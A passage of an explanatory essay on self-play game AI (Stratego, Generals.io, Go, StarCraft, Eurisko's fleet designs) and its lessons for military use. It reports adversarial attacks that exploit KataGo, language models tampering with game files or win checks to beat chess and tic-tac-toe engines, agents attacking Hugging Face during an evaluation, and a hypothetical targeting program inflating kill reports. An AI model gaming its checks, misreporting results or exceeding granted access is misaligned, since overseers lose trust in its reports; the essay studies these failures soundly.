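*r*ⁱ is the ordinary payoff, πⁱ(*a*ⁱ) is the probability that the player now chooses action *a*ⁱ, and the superscript −*i* marks the opponent. The first logarithm is the penalty, which grows as the player uses an action more often than the reference strategy does. The second adds the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff, which keeps the game zero-sum. η sets the size of the penalties. In the ordinary game, a player's incentive to change strategy depends only on what the opponent is doing. The penalty adds an incentive that depends on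 how far the player has already moved from the reference strategy, and this makes the circling die down until both strategies stop changing.

They come to rest in the wrong place, because the fines distort the game. R-NaD therefore makes the resting point the new reference and starts again. Perolat and colleagues begin their example with both references at 99.9 per cent heads and η at 0.2. They report where the players first come to rest, and solving the same equations for the later rounds gives the rest of this table:

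| | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |
| After round 4 | 50% | 50% |

Regret matching relies on the average of a player's past strategies. Computing that average with neural networks is awkward because it requires storing every past network or training another to imitate their mixture. R-NaD avoids this because its latest strategy converges.

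The proof of convergence assumes exact calculation, which DeepNash's network only approximates. Measuring how close DeepNash came to an equilibrium would require finding a best response to it, which Perolat and colleagues say is computationally intractable in Stratego. They did find and fix one exploitable flaw. The network gave every legal move at least a tiny probability, so an opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for a blunder. A final stage of training removed the least likely moves.

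DeepNash won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and took third place in the site's rankings. At the 2023 World Championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it, so DeepMind's (2022) announcement that Stratego "has now been mastered" was premature. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, add that the strongest players had mostly left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there didn't know they were playing a program and so had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. They built a rival program and so have an interest in making these criticisms, but the championship results support their criticisms.

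### Ataraxos

The rival program, Ataraxos, has three networks. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time. The move network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. These two networks learn from the same self-play games. The setup network supplies the starting boards, and the results show which setups and moves tended to win.

Ataraxos is also penalised during training for departing from a reference strategy, but its reference for moves never changes. That reference is to pick a movable piece at random, then pick one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty shrinks as training goes on, and so does the size of each adjustment to the network. Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to a reserve of energy. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast, then lost its variety, had little capacity left to learn,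 and was often easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, the program remained weak.

The belief network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games the finished program played against itself, in which every piece's identity is recorded. It predicts the unknown pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can generate a complete and plausible enemy army on demand.

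This allows Ataraxos to search during play. It draws a sample of possible enemy arrangements from the belief network, with likely ones coming up more often, rather than considering all 10³³. For each candidate move, it continues the game from these positions, using the move network to choose for both sides, and averages the estimated results. It then raises the probability of the moves that came out well, lowers the others, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities. In its main match, Ataraxos looked 40 moves ahead, counting both sides, with the number of continuations set to 1,000, and took about 1.26 seconds a move.

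Sokota and colleagues tested what each part of the search contributes. They report the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. They warn, however, that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that assumes the enemy set up and moved at random | 2,148 |
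| Search with no penalty for departing from the move network | 1,733 |

In the last row, nothing limits how far the search can depart from Ataraxos's own move network, and the program is far weaker than with no search at all. The enemy in the search's continuations plays exactly like that network, so the search finds moves that work against that opponent and fail against others. The full version searches just as deeply but limits how far its choices can depart from what the move network would have done.

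Ataraxos was trained on 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week, and its belief network on four for another four days. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, and estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train. Ataraxos also needed 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the saving.

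Ataraxos's opponent in the main match was Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) dates the match to July 2025. Sokota and colleagues wanted to give him a fair chance of finding a weakness, so they spread 20 games over three weeks and told him that the program would not adapt to his play. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, the probability of a result this lopsided in its favour would have been less than 3 in 10,000. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could study the program's play between them, but that should have helped him.

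At the World Championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Its margins were smaller in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side where single games depend more on chance. In Barrage, the move network alone beat Niemeijer 26 to 21 with 3 draws, and the version with search beat him 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Ataraxos has never played DeepNash, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works. Twenty games against one expert also cannot rule out a weakness that he failed to find, and people did find one in Go programs that had looked just as dominant.

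### Generals.io: winning as the only reward

Generals.io is an online game on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player starts with a single square, the general, and raises an army by taking territory. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them. Both players move at the same time, twice a second, and whoever captures the enemy's general wins.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program that received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. It used even less game theory than Ataraxos, with no search and only a small bonus for staying unpredictable. A program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy's general on a full-sized map, so they began training with the two generals two to six squares apart and widened the gap in stages.

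After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's players regard as the best ever, by 189 games to 67. It also beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, by 32 to 18, though this is much weaker evidence (one-tailed *p* = 0.032). The program won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings while it was playing.

An earlier version shows what can go wrong with less computing. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, the project's own account, describes how self-play always led that version to gather an army and attack. This style got it into the top 100, but players who knew how to defend could beat it. Its designer then added rewards for holding more land, troops and castles than the opponent. In theory, rewards of this kind don't change which strategy is best, but different weights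 produced visibly different players. One expanded, another hoarded troops, and another went after castles. All of them beat the version without the extra rewards.

Straka and colleagues found that such rewards still help early in learning, adding about 150 Elo points after a day and 90 after two. The final program had about ten times as much training as in that test and reached the top level of play without them. This matters for Wiener's warning because every extra reward is another number that the programmer can get wrong.

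### Bluffs that nobody programmed

Both Stratego programs learned to bluff, though neither was rewarded for bluffing. In one game on Gravon, DeepNash chased an enemy Colonel (8) with an unrevealed Scout, as a player might with the Marshal. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed Marshal and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash moved its real Marshal in a way that looked like a bluff, and the opponent attacked it with a Colonel and lost the Colonel. As in poker, a strategy that is hard to exploit has to include some bluffs, so weak pieces must sometimes chase as strong ones do. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might see it.

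DeepNash also gave up material to protect information. In one position its General (9) could have taken a Captain (6), but the program gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the General. In another it was behind by a Major and a Colonel, but none of its remaining pieces had been revealed, while the opponent's Marshal, General and several other strong pieces had. DeepNash estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won. A player can also give up material to gain information by attacking an unknown piece with a Scout, which is usually lost but forces the opponent to reveal the piece.

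Ataraxos plays less like a person. It leaves its Flag without a full ring of Bombs about a third of the time and puts strong pieces near the front more often than people do. It avoids some common bluffs and makes others that good players consider far too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent, which some players find rude. Gabriele Farina, who worked on Ataraxos, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that people may get scared when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't overcorrect or give its secrets away.

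The Generals.io program seems to have learned to estimate where the enemy's general is. Straka and colleagues found a component of its network that focuses on particular areas of the map. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, it focused on the correct three-by-three block 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. They don't claim to have shown that the program uses this component to choose its moves.

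### What a war does not provide

All this learning depended on fixed rules, an exact simulator, an undisputed winner and a huge supply of games that each took little computing to play. War, like Stratego, involves hidden forces and bluffing, but it has none of these four things.

Unlike a Stratego player, an enemy in war can add forces or bring in a third army partway through, and weapons change, as Wiener pointed out. A program can still play well after small changes to the rules. Ataraxos played Niemeijer under a rule that declared a draw after 200 moves without a battle. It had trained with a limit of 100 moves, yet it did better than versions trained with the correct limit. But its designers knew the correct limit and could test both versions under it.

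A simulator of a war is also much harder to check. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and it matched the real game on every square at every turn. Armed forces can compare a simulation with past battles, but they can't rerun a battle to see what would have happened if a commander had chosen differently. They also have nothing like 163 million wars to learn from, so a program would have to train on simulated wars, as Wiener expected, and it would pick up the simulator's errors.

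An undisputed winner may be the hardest feature of Stratego to reproduce when training an AI for war. Capturing the Flag settles a game of Stratego, and one side's win is always the other's loss. Governments can disagree about who won a war, and both sides can end up worse off than if they had never fought. Before training could begin, somebody would have to turn ships, cities, lives and alliances into a single score, the step that worried Wiener.

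Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", which may include some narrow military tasks. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej*, a Polish news report, lists military operations among the possible uses and quotes Farina as saying that a human must have the final say on whether to follow a recommendation. He adds that people must be able to assess the basis of such a system's decisions before anyone deploys it. Ataraxos currently gives probabilities for its moves and an estimate of its chances, but no reasons that a commander could check.

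## Go: a superhuman program beaten by weak opponents

Go players can see the whole board, so a program can search ahead as it would in chess. They take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four of five games in 2016, and later programs are far stronger. Yet in 2022 researchers built an opponent that beat one of the best programs almost every time but lost to amateurs.

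### How KataGo learns

The losing program was KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. It learns in the style of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes KataGo's learning method in detail.

KataGo's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts from the current position and at each step follows the move *c* with the highest value of

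$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, which the network then evaluates. *V̄*(*c*) is the average estimate over the positions explored so far after move *c*, and π̂(*c*) is the network's probability for that move. *N* counts the positions explored from this point, *n*(*c*) counts those that follow move *c*, and α sets how much the search explores. The opponent's replies come from the same rule, seen from the opponent's side. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network recommends and the search has neglected.

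Each addition to the tree is called a visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. It plays both sides of its training games this way, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search explored most and its estimates towards the actual results. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to train on.

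By 2022 KataGo had received the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of training on one Nvidia V100 processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that without any search it played like one of the top 100 players in Europe, and that with 4,096 search visits per move it was much stronger than any human.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary with much the same method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't need access to its weights. Because the adversary began by playing at random, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

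A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first weakness the adversary found was that KataGo, playing without search, could be induced to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

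They repeated the attack on the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

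These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five. The search relies on the network to judge every position before the end of the game, so if the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search misses the danger until it gets close to the capture. The adversary also learned to set its traps further ahead. In a sample of games, the last chance to save the game came about six moves before the capture when KataGo had 1,600 visits, and about eight moves before when it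 had ten million.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, playing the public on the KGS Go server. But its trick is easy to learn. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

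Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had not trained against, even though its search modelled their replies on KataGo's. People using the ring attack did much better, beating both programs and the Chinese program FineArt.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, since a best response would do at least as well as the adversary. If the players alternate colours, an equilibrium player wins at least half of its games on average. KataGo with 4,096 visits won fewer than 3 per cent of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

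Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but a real program learns mostly from positions it reaches when playing itself. Suppose KataGo misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one self-play game in 10,000. Correcting the mistake would improve its results in training by at most 0.01 percentage points, so training would do little to fix it. An opponent who could steer every game into such a position would win every time. Ratings based on ordinary opponents would not reveal the problem.

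Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome resembles rock-paper-scissors, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary. Earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

The same gap appears in a two-player card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The comparison uses only one training run per agent, so the exact figure may change with more runs.

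### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested his defence and two of their own. They wanted a program that takes a lot of computing power to attack and can't be led into game-losing blunders that a person would avoid.

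| Defence | Original or earlier attacks won | New attack won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% at 4,096 visits | |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | under 5% at 256 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The new attacks usually came from training the old adversary further against the defended program. The attack in the second row was weaker when the program searched more, and won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another version of the ring attack won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits against the resulting network, from May 2024.

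Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. An adversary trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, still won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent of games, so the defence made KataGo harder to attack.

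The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that the network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits. It was also vulnerable to the ring attack, so they now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. They can't rule out that a larger transformer would do better.

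A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, asked whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could fix, or an endless supply of them. The evidence is mixed. Wu noted in a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the nine-round program and the transformer are still attacks on rings, which might suggest that there is only one large fault. But KataGo had to learn to handle each variation separately, though the variations make little difference to a person. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. However, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds.

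They also suggest trying the methods behind DeepNash and other programs designed to approach an equilibrium, but did not test any of them in Go.

### AlphaStar's league

Another approach is to search for weaknesses during training, from the start. DeepMind did this in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league of agents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the three roles that agents had in this league.

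The main agents are meant to play well. They train against themselves and the rest of the league, including earlier versions, and each opponent's win rate determines how often they face it. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy therefore has to face it again, which counteracts the cycling seen at sites A and B. Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for strategies that beat them. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the exploiters periodically go back to the version that imitates people, so that the league keeps meeting different strategies. The discarded versions stay in the league as opponents.

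AlphaStar defeated professional players, but there are signs that its main agents still had weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt the league, inferred from AlphaStar's results that a newly reset exploiter could become competitive with the main agent within a single training period. In the rebuilt league, one such period took more than ten days. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training in another two-player game by freezing each trained agent and training an exploiter against it. League training and policy-space response oracles, a related method that keeps adding best responses to a pool of strategies, both made agents harder to exploit than training without an opponent did. But the exploiter eventually beat every agent more than half the time, so none of the methods had reached an equilibrium.

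A league can correct only the weaknesses that its exploiters find, and in a large game many remain. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2025) searched more systematically for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. His method divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and looks in each cell for situations where the program does much worse than another policy would. The resulting map of weaknesses includes situations in which the program mishandles the offside rule.

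### Taking actions away

An opponent can also do damage by limiting the actions available to a program. In *When Actions Disappear* (May 2026), Kujur trained agents by self-play on small poker games and let an attacker remove legal actions, such as raising, before the agent chose. The agent always had at least one action left and had no information about the interference. The attacker learned by trial and error which removals did the most damage.

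The games were versions of Leduc hold'em with increasingly large decks. The figures are the agent's average result per hand:

| Agent's decision points | Nothing removed | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Targeting matters more than the number of removals. In a separate test on the smallest of these games, Kujur had the random and learned attackers interfere at the same number of decision points, and the learned one still did more than twice as much damage. It concentrated on situations that came up often and where the removed action was valuable. When the attacker couldn't see the agent's private card, it did less damage, but still much more than random removal.

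An agent that had trained normally lost 0.58 a hand when the removals began, but 2.65 after further training under them. A likely reason is that its self-play opponent was also training and learned to exploit the missing actions. Training with random removals was a weak defence. One version cut the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, though both figures are quite uncertain, and another didn't help.

This failure differs in kind from KataGo's because the Go adversary only made legal moves, while Kujur's attacker changed the game by removing actions. Any player who can no longer raise is worse off, and the study doesn't establish how much of the loss better play could have avoided. Its games are also tiny, with at most five actions to choose from. Still, an enemy who jams a radio link or disables a sensor is also removing actions, and would presumably choose the ones that matter most.

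### What an enemy with a copy could do

Wang and colleagues needed an accurate simulator and a copy of KataGo that they could query freely and that stayed the same while they trained against it. An enemy might get a copy of a military program by capturing a drone, stealing the software or buying a commercial product based on the same network. Secrecy offers limited protection. Pelrine beat a program on KGS with a trick learned from games against a different version, so an attack developed on a public system may also work on a secret one that learned in the same way.

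Changing the program often would help somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest KataGo network worked well against one earlier version and poorly against a much earlier one. But every new version needs testing and may have new weaknesses. The attacker's biggest obstacle is probably the lack of an accurate simulator. This matters less for narrow tasks such as flying a fighter aircraft, where programs already learn in simulators and an enemy could build one too.

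Armed forces that want to know how a program will fare against a determined enemy therefore can't rely on its record against experts. They should freeze the program, pay people to train attackers against it, and repeat this after every fix. Some defence researchers are working on related tools. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for many different ways to win on both sides of a contest, whereas self-play looks for one robust strategy. The team, several of whose members work for the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, has so far tested the method on Pong and two chasing games.

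Human supervisors might catch an attack like the one on KataGo if they watched the board, since people can easily see that the ring is in danger. An operator who watched only KataGo's own estimate would have seen a chance of winning above 99 per cent until it was too late to save the game. This is close to Wiener's worry about operators who have a working switch but don't know when to use it.

People have exploitable habits too. Napoleon profited from Wurmser's rigidity, and commanders have long fallen for feints. Nobody knows how exploitable the best human Go players are by the standard applied to KataGo, because nobody can train for months against a fixed copy of a professional. However, one update can fix every copy of a program at once, while an army has to retrain its officers one by one.

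However, a person who loses to a trick usually changes how they play before the next game, while the program on KGS kept losing to the same one. Officers also differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. But if an armed force runs the same network on a thousand aircraft, an enemy who finds a way to beat one can try it on all the others before the force updates the network.

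## Fleet design and chess: programs that won by means nobody intended

The adversary that beat KataGo used only legal moves to exploit a weakness in its opponent. A program that searches for ways to win can also find weaknesses in the game itself. It may find a legal strategy that people had overlooked, or one that works only because of an error in the simulation. If it has access to the computer running the game, it may even change the position or the score directly.

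### Eurisko's search

Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko, a program meant to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. One of its tasks was designing fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a naval wargame set in the science-fiction world of Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than 100 pages of rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat counted about 50 choices per ship, such as armour, engines and fuel, with about ten options for each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. Most battles took little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

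Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run their own optimisation using linear programming, which also produced a fleet of about twenty very large ships.

Eurisko altered the fleet at random, threw out illegal versions, and simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each. After a battle it listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The rules that survived, such as "more armour is better", then guided later changes. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all three with a lower rating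 and tried a very different design next.

Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the first win and Eurisko with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. A forum post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, argues that even 40 per cent is probably too generous to Eurisko, because Lenat was promoting his software, and that the program was just a tool for simulations too tedious to do by hand. The tournament results can't settle this, because they show only that the fleets were good, and the account of who thought of what is Lenat's own. In either case, the designs came from searching the rules by simulation, and nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

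### The 1981 and 1982 fleets

Eurisko's fleet for the July 1981 tournament had 96 ships. Most were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small missile weapons, with no big guns. The program had found a rule that the right choice in this game is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it, which is why it stopped at 96 ships instead of 100.

In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. This favoured Eurisko, because the opponent had started with only about 20. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had 1. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Human players could also come up with the idea, since a similar but less extreme fleet came second.

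Some details depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit did no harm. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage under the game's rules for allocating hits.

The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed and very agile ship that normal weapons couldn't hit. Eurisko found this idea by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a beaten fleet and the winners fired at it round after round without success. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it could leave the little ship in the front line, withdraw the others, repair them and start again. It could do this as often as it liked and fight to the end only when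 it was ahead. If each restart independently gave it a one in five chance of getting ahead, its chance of getting ahead at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The opponent did his own calculations and surrendered.

Damaged ships could also leave the battle by trading places with fuel tenders. The rules required each fleet to hold some tenders back from the fighting. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, explains that his side used warships as tenders and swapped them with moderately damaged ships at the front. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but other players had used it only in desperation.

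The organisers banned repairs and made the swap slower for 1982. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the event. By then Eurisko had general rules about the game that still applied. It won again with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour.

Lenat thought the changes had created more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new ones, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank, because it would otherwise have reduced the whole fleet's agility. The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back, and he told Johnson that they had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

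### Hide-and-seek

Eurisko had a person checking its work every morning. In an OpenAI experiment, programs found loopholes without that help, by competing with each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. At each moment, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite, so the game was zero-sum. Neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

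| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Climb into the shelter with a ramp |
| 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

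Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last step. Surfing worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and holding on to it could therefore move the box along with itself, which a real person cannot do.

The agents found other flaws. Packt Hub, a trade publication, lists hiders who used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers who ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it indefinitely. In the main experiment, agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the area.

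The hiders' answer to surfing shows that competition can limit the damage from a loophole, at least when the loophole hurts an opponent who is also learning. Even so, small teams of hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and their scores continued to fall. The competition also left the simulation's faulty physics in place, so the hiders spent time defending against something that could never happen outside it.

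### Changing the board

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, told several language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the game's files. Some tampered with the game, for instance by changing the stored position, instead of trying to play better chess.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. The opponent's program played perfectly, so no legal sequence of moves could beat it. Most often, the models that cheated edited the file that recorded the board. They removed the opponent's pieces, gave themselves an extra turn or set up a position one move from victory. Less commonly, they tried to rewrite the code that decided who had won. Some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent's program with a weaker one. When told to avoid losing, models frequently left the game unfinished.

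Honest play has little or no chance of success in these tests, so they don't show how often a model would cheat at a task it could do properly. A model might also treat the accessible files as part of the puzzle. Tournament organisers can rely on human players to know that altering the scoresheet is forbidden, but people who give a program a goal and access to a computer may have to state such rules explicitly.

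The behaviour doesn't require a language model. Johnson describes a rule inside Eurisko whose rating kept rising, as if it had made a valuable discovery. Lenat found that it only looked for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. In a much more serious case, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI testing organisation METR, examined the attack.

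### If the game stands for a war

A tournament entry has to satisfy only the published rules, so Eurisko's ships with 101 people aboard were as legal as its heavy armour. Lenat wrote that his goal was to win the tournament, not to break new ground in real warfare, and he thought few of the discoveries would apply to real navies. The crew trick becomes a mistake only when somebody uses the game to plan a real fleet. It is less clear whether many cheap ships would beat a few expensive ones at sea, because that depends on how close the game's prices and damage tables are to the real ones.

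An unexpected strategy that would also work in a real war threatens whichever side hasn't prepared for it. The Traveller players who lost to 96 slow ships could play again, and the organisers could change the rules before the next tournament. A navy that loses its fleet this way may not get another chance, and a ban that governments agree on after the war won't reverse the defeat.

Such a strategy can also be unacceptable to the side that uses it. Sinking a damaged ship makes sense under rules that count the fleet's agility but ignore the crew's lives, and Wiener warned about this kind of faulty scoring.

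A plan that relies on an error in the simulator has the opposite problem, because it fails as soon as the fighting starts. Running more simulated battles won't reveal the error, since the plan succeeds in all of them. The people who suffer the loss also had no part in writing the simulator and no reason to distrust it.

Tampering is harder to define in war than in chess, because jamming an enemy's sensors or breaking into its computers is an ordinary part of fighting. The danger is that it may be easier for a program to change its own side's records than to defeat the enemy. If a commander judges a targeting program by how many enemy vehicles its reports list as destroyed, the program could improve its score by counting doubtful hits as kills. The commander would then think the battle was going better than it was. A chess referee can compare the board with the list of moves, but in a battle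 those reports may be the only evidence for days. A program could also avoid losing by refusing to take part, as the models that quit tic-tac-toe did. If told above all not to lose ships, it could keep them all in port.

### Inspecting the designs first

The search can still be useful if people examine what it finds before they rely on it, and Lenat's work on computer chips is good evidence of that. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb was to make two separate things coincide. In the wargame, this rule had led to warships that doubled as fuel tenders, and to fighters that travelled to battle without a carrier and then dropped the extra equipment. It also led to a design for a chip in which one piece of metal controls both the gate above it and the gate below it. Lenat reports that engineers made a chip from this idea, the first of its multi-layered kind.

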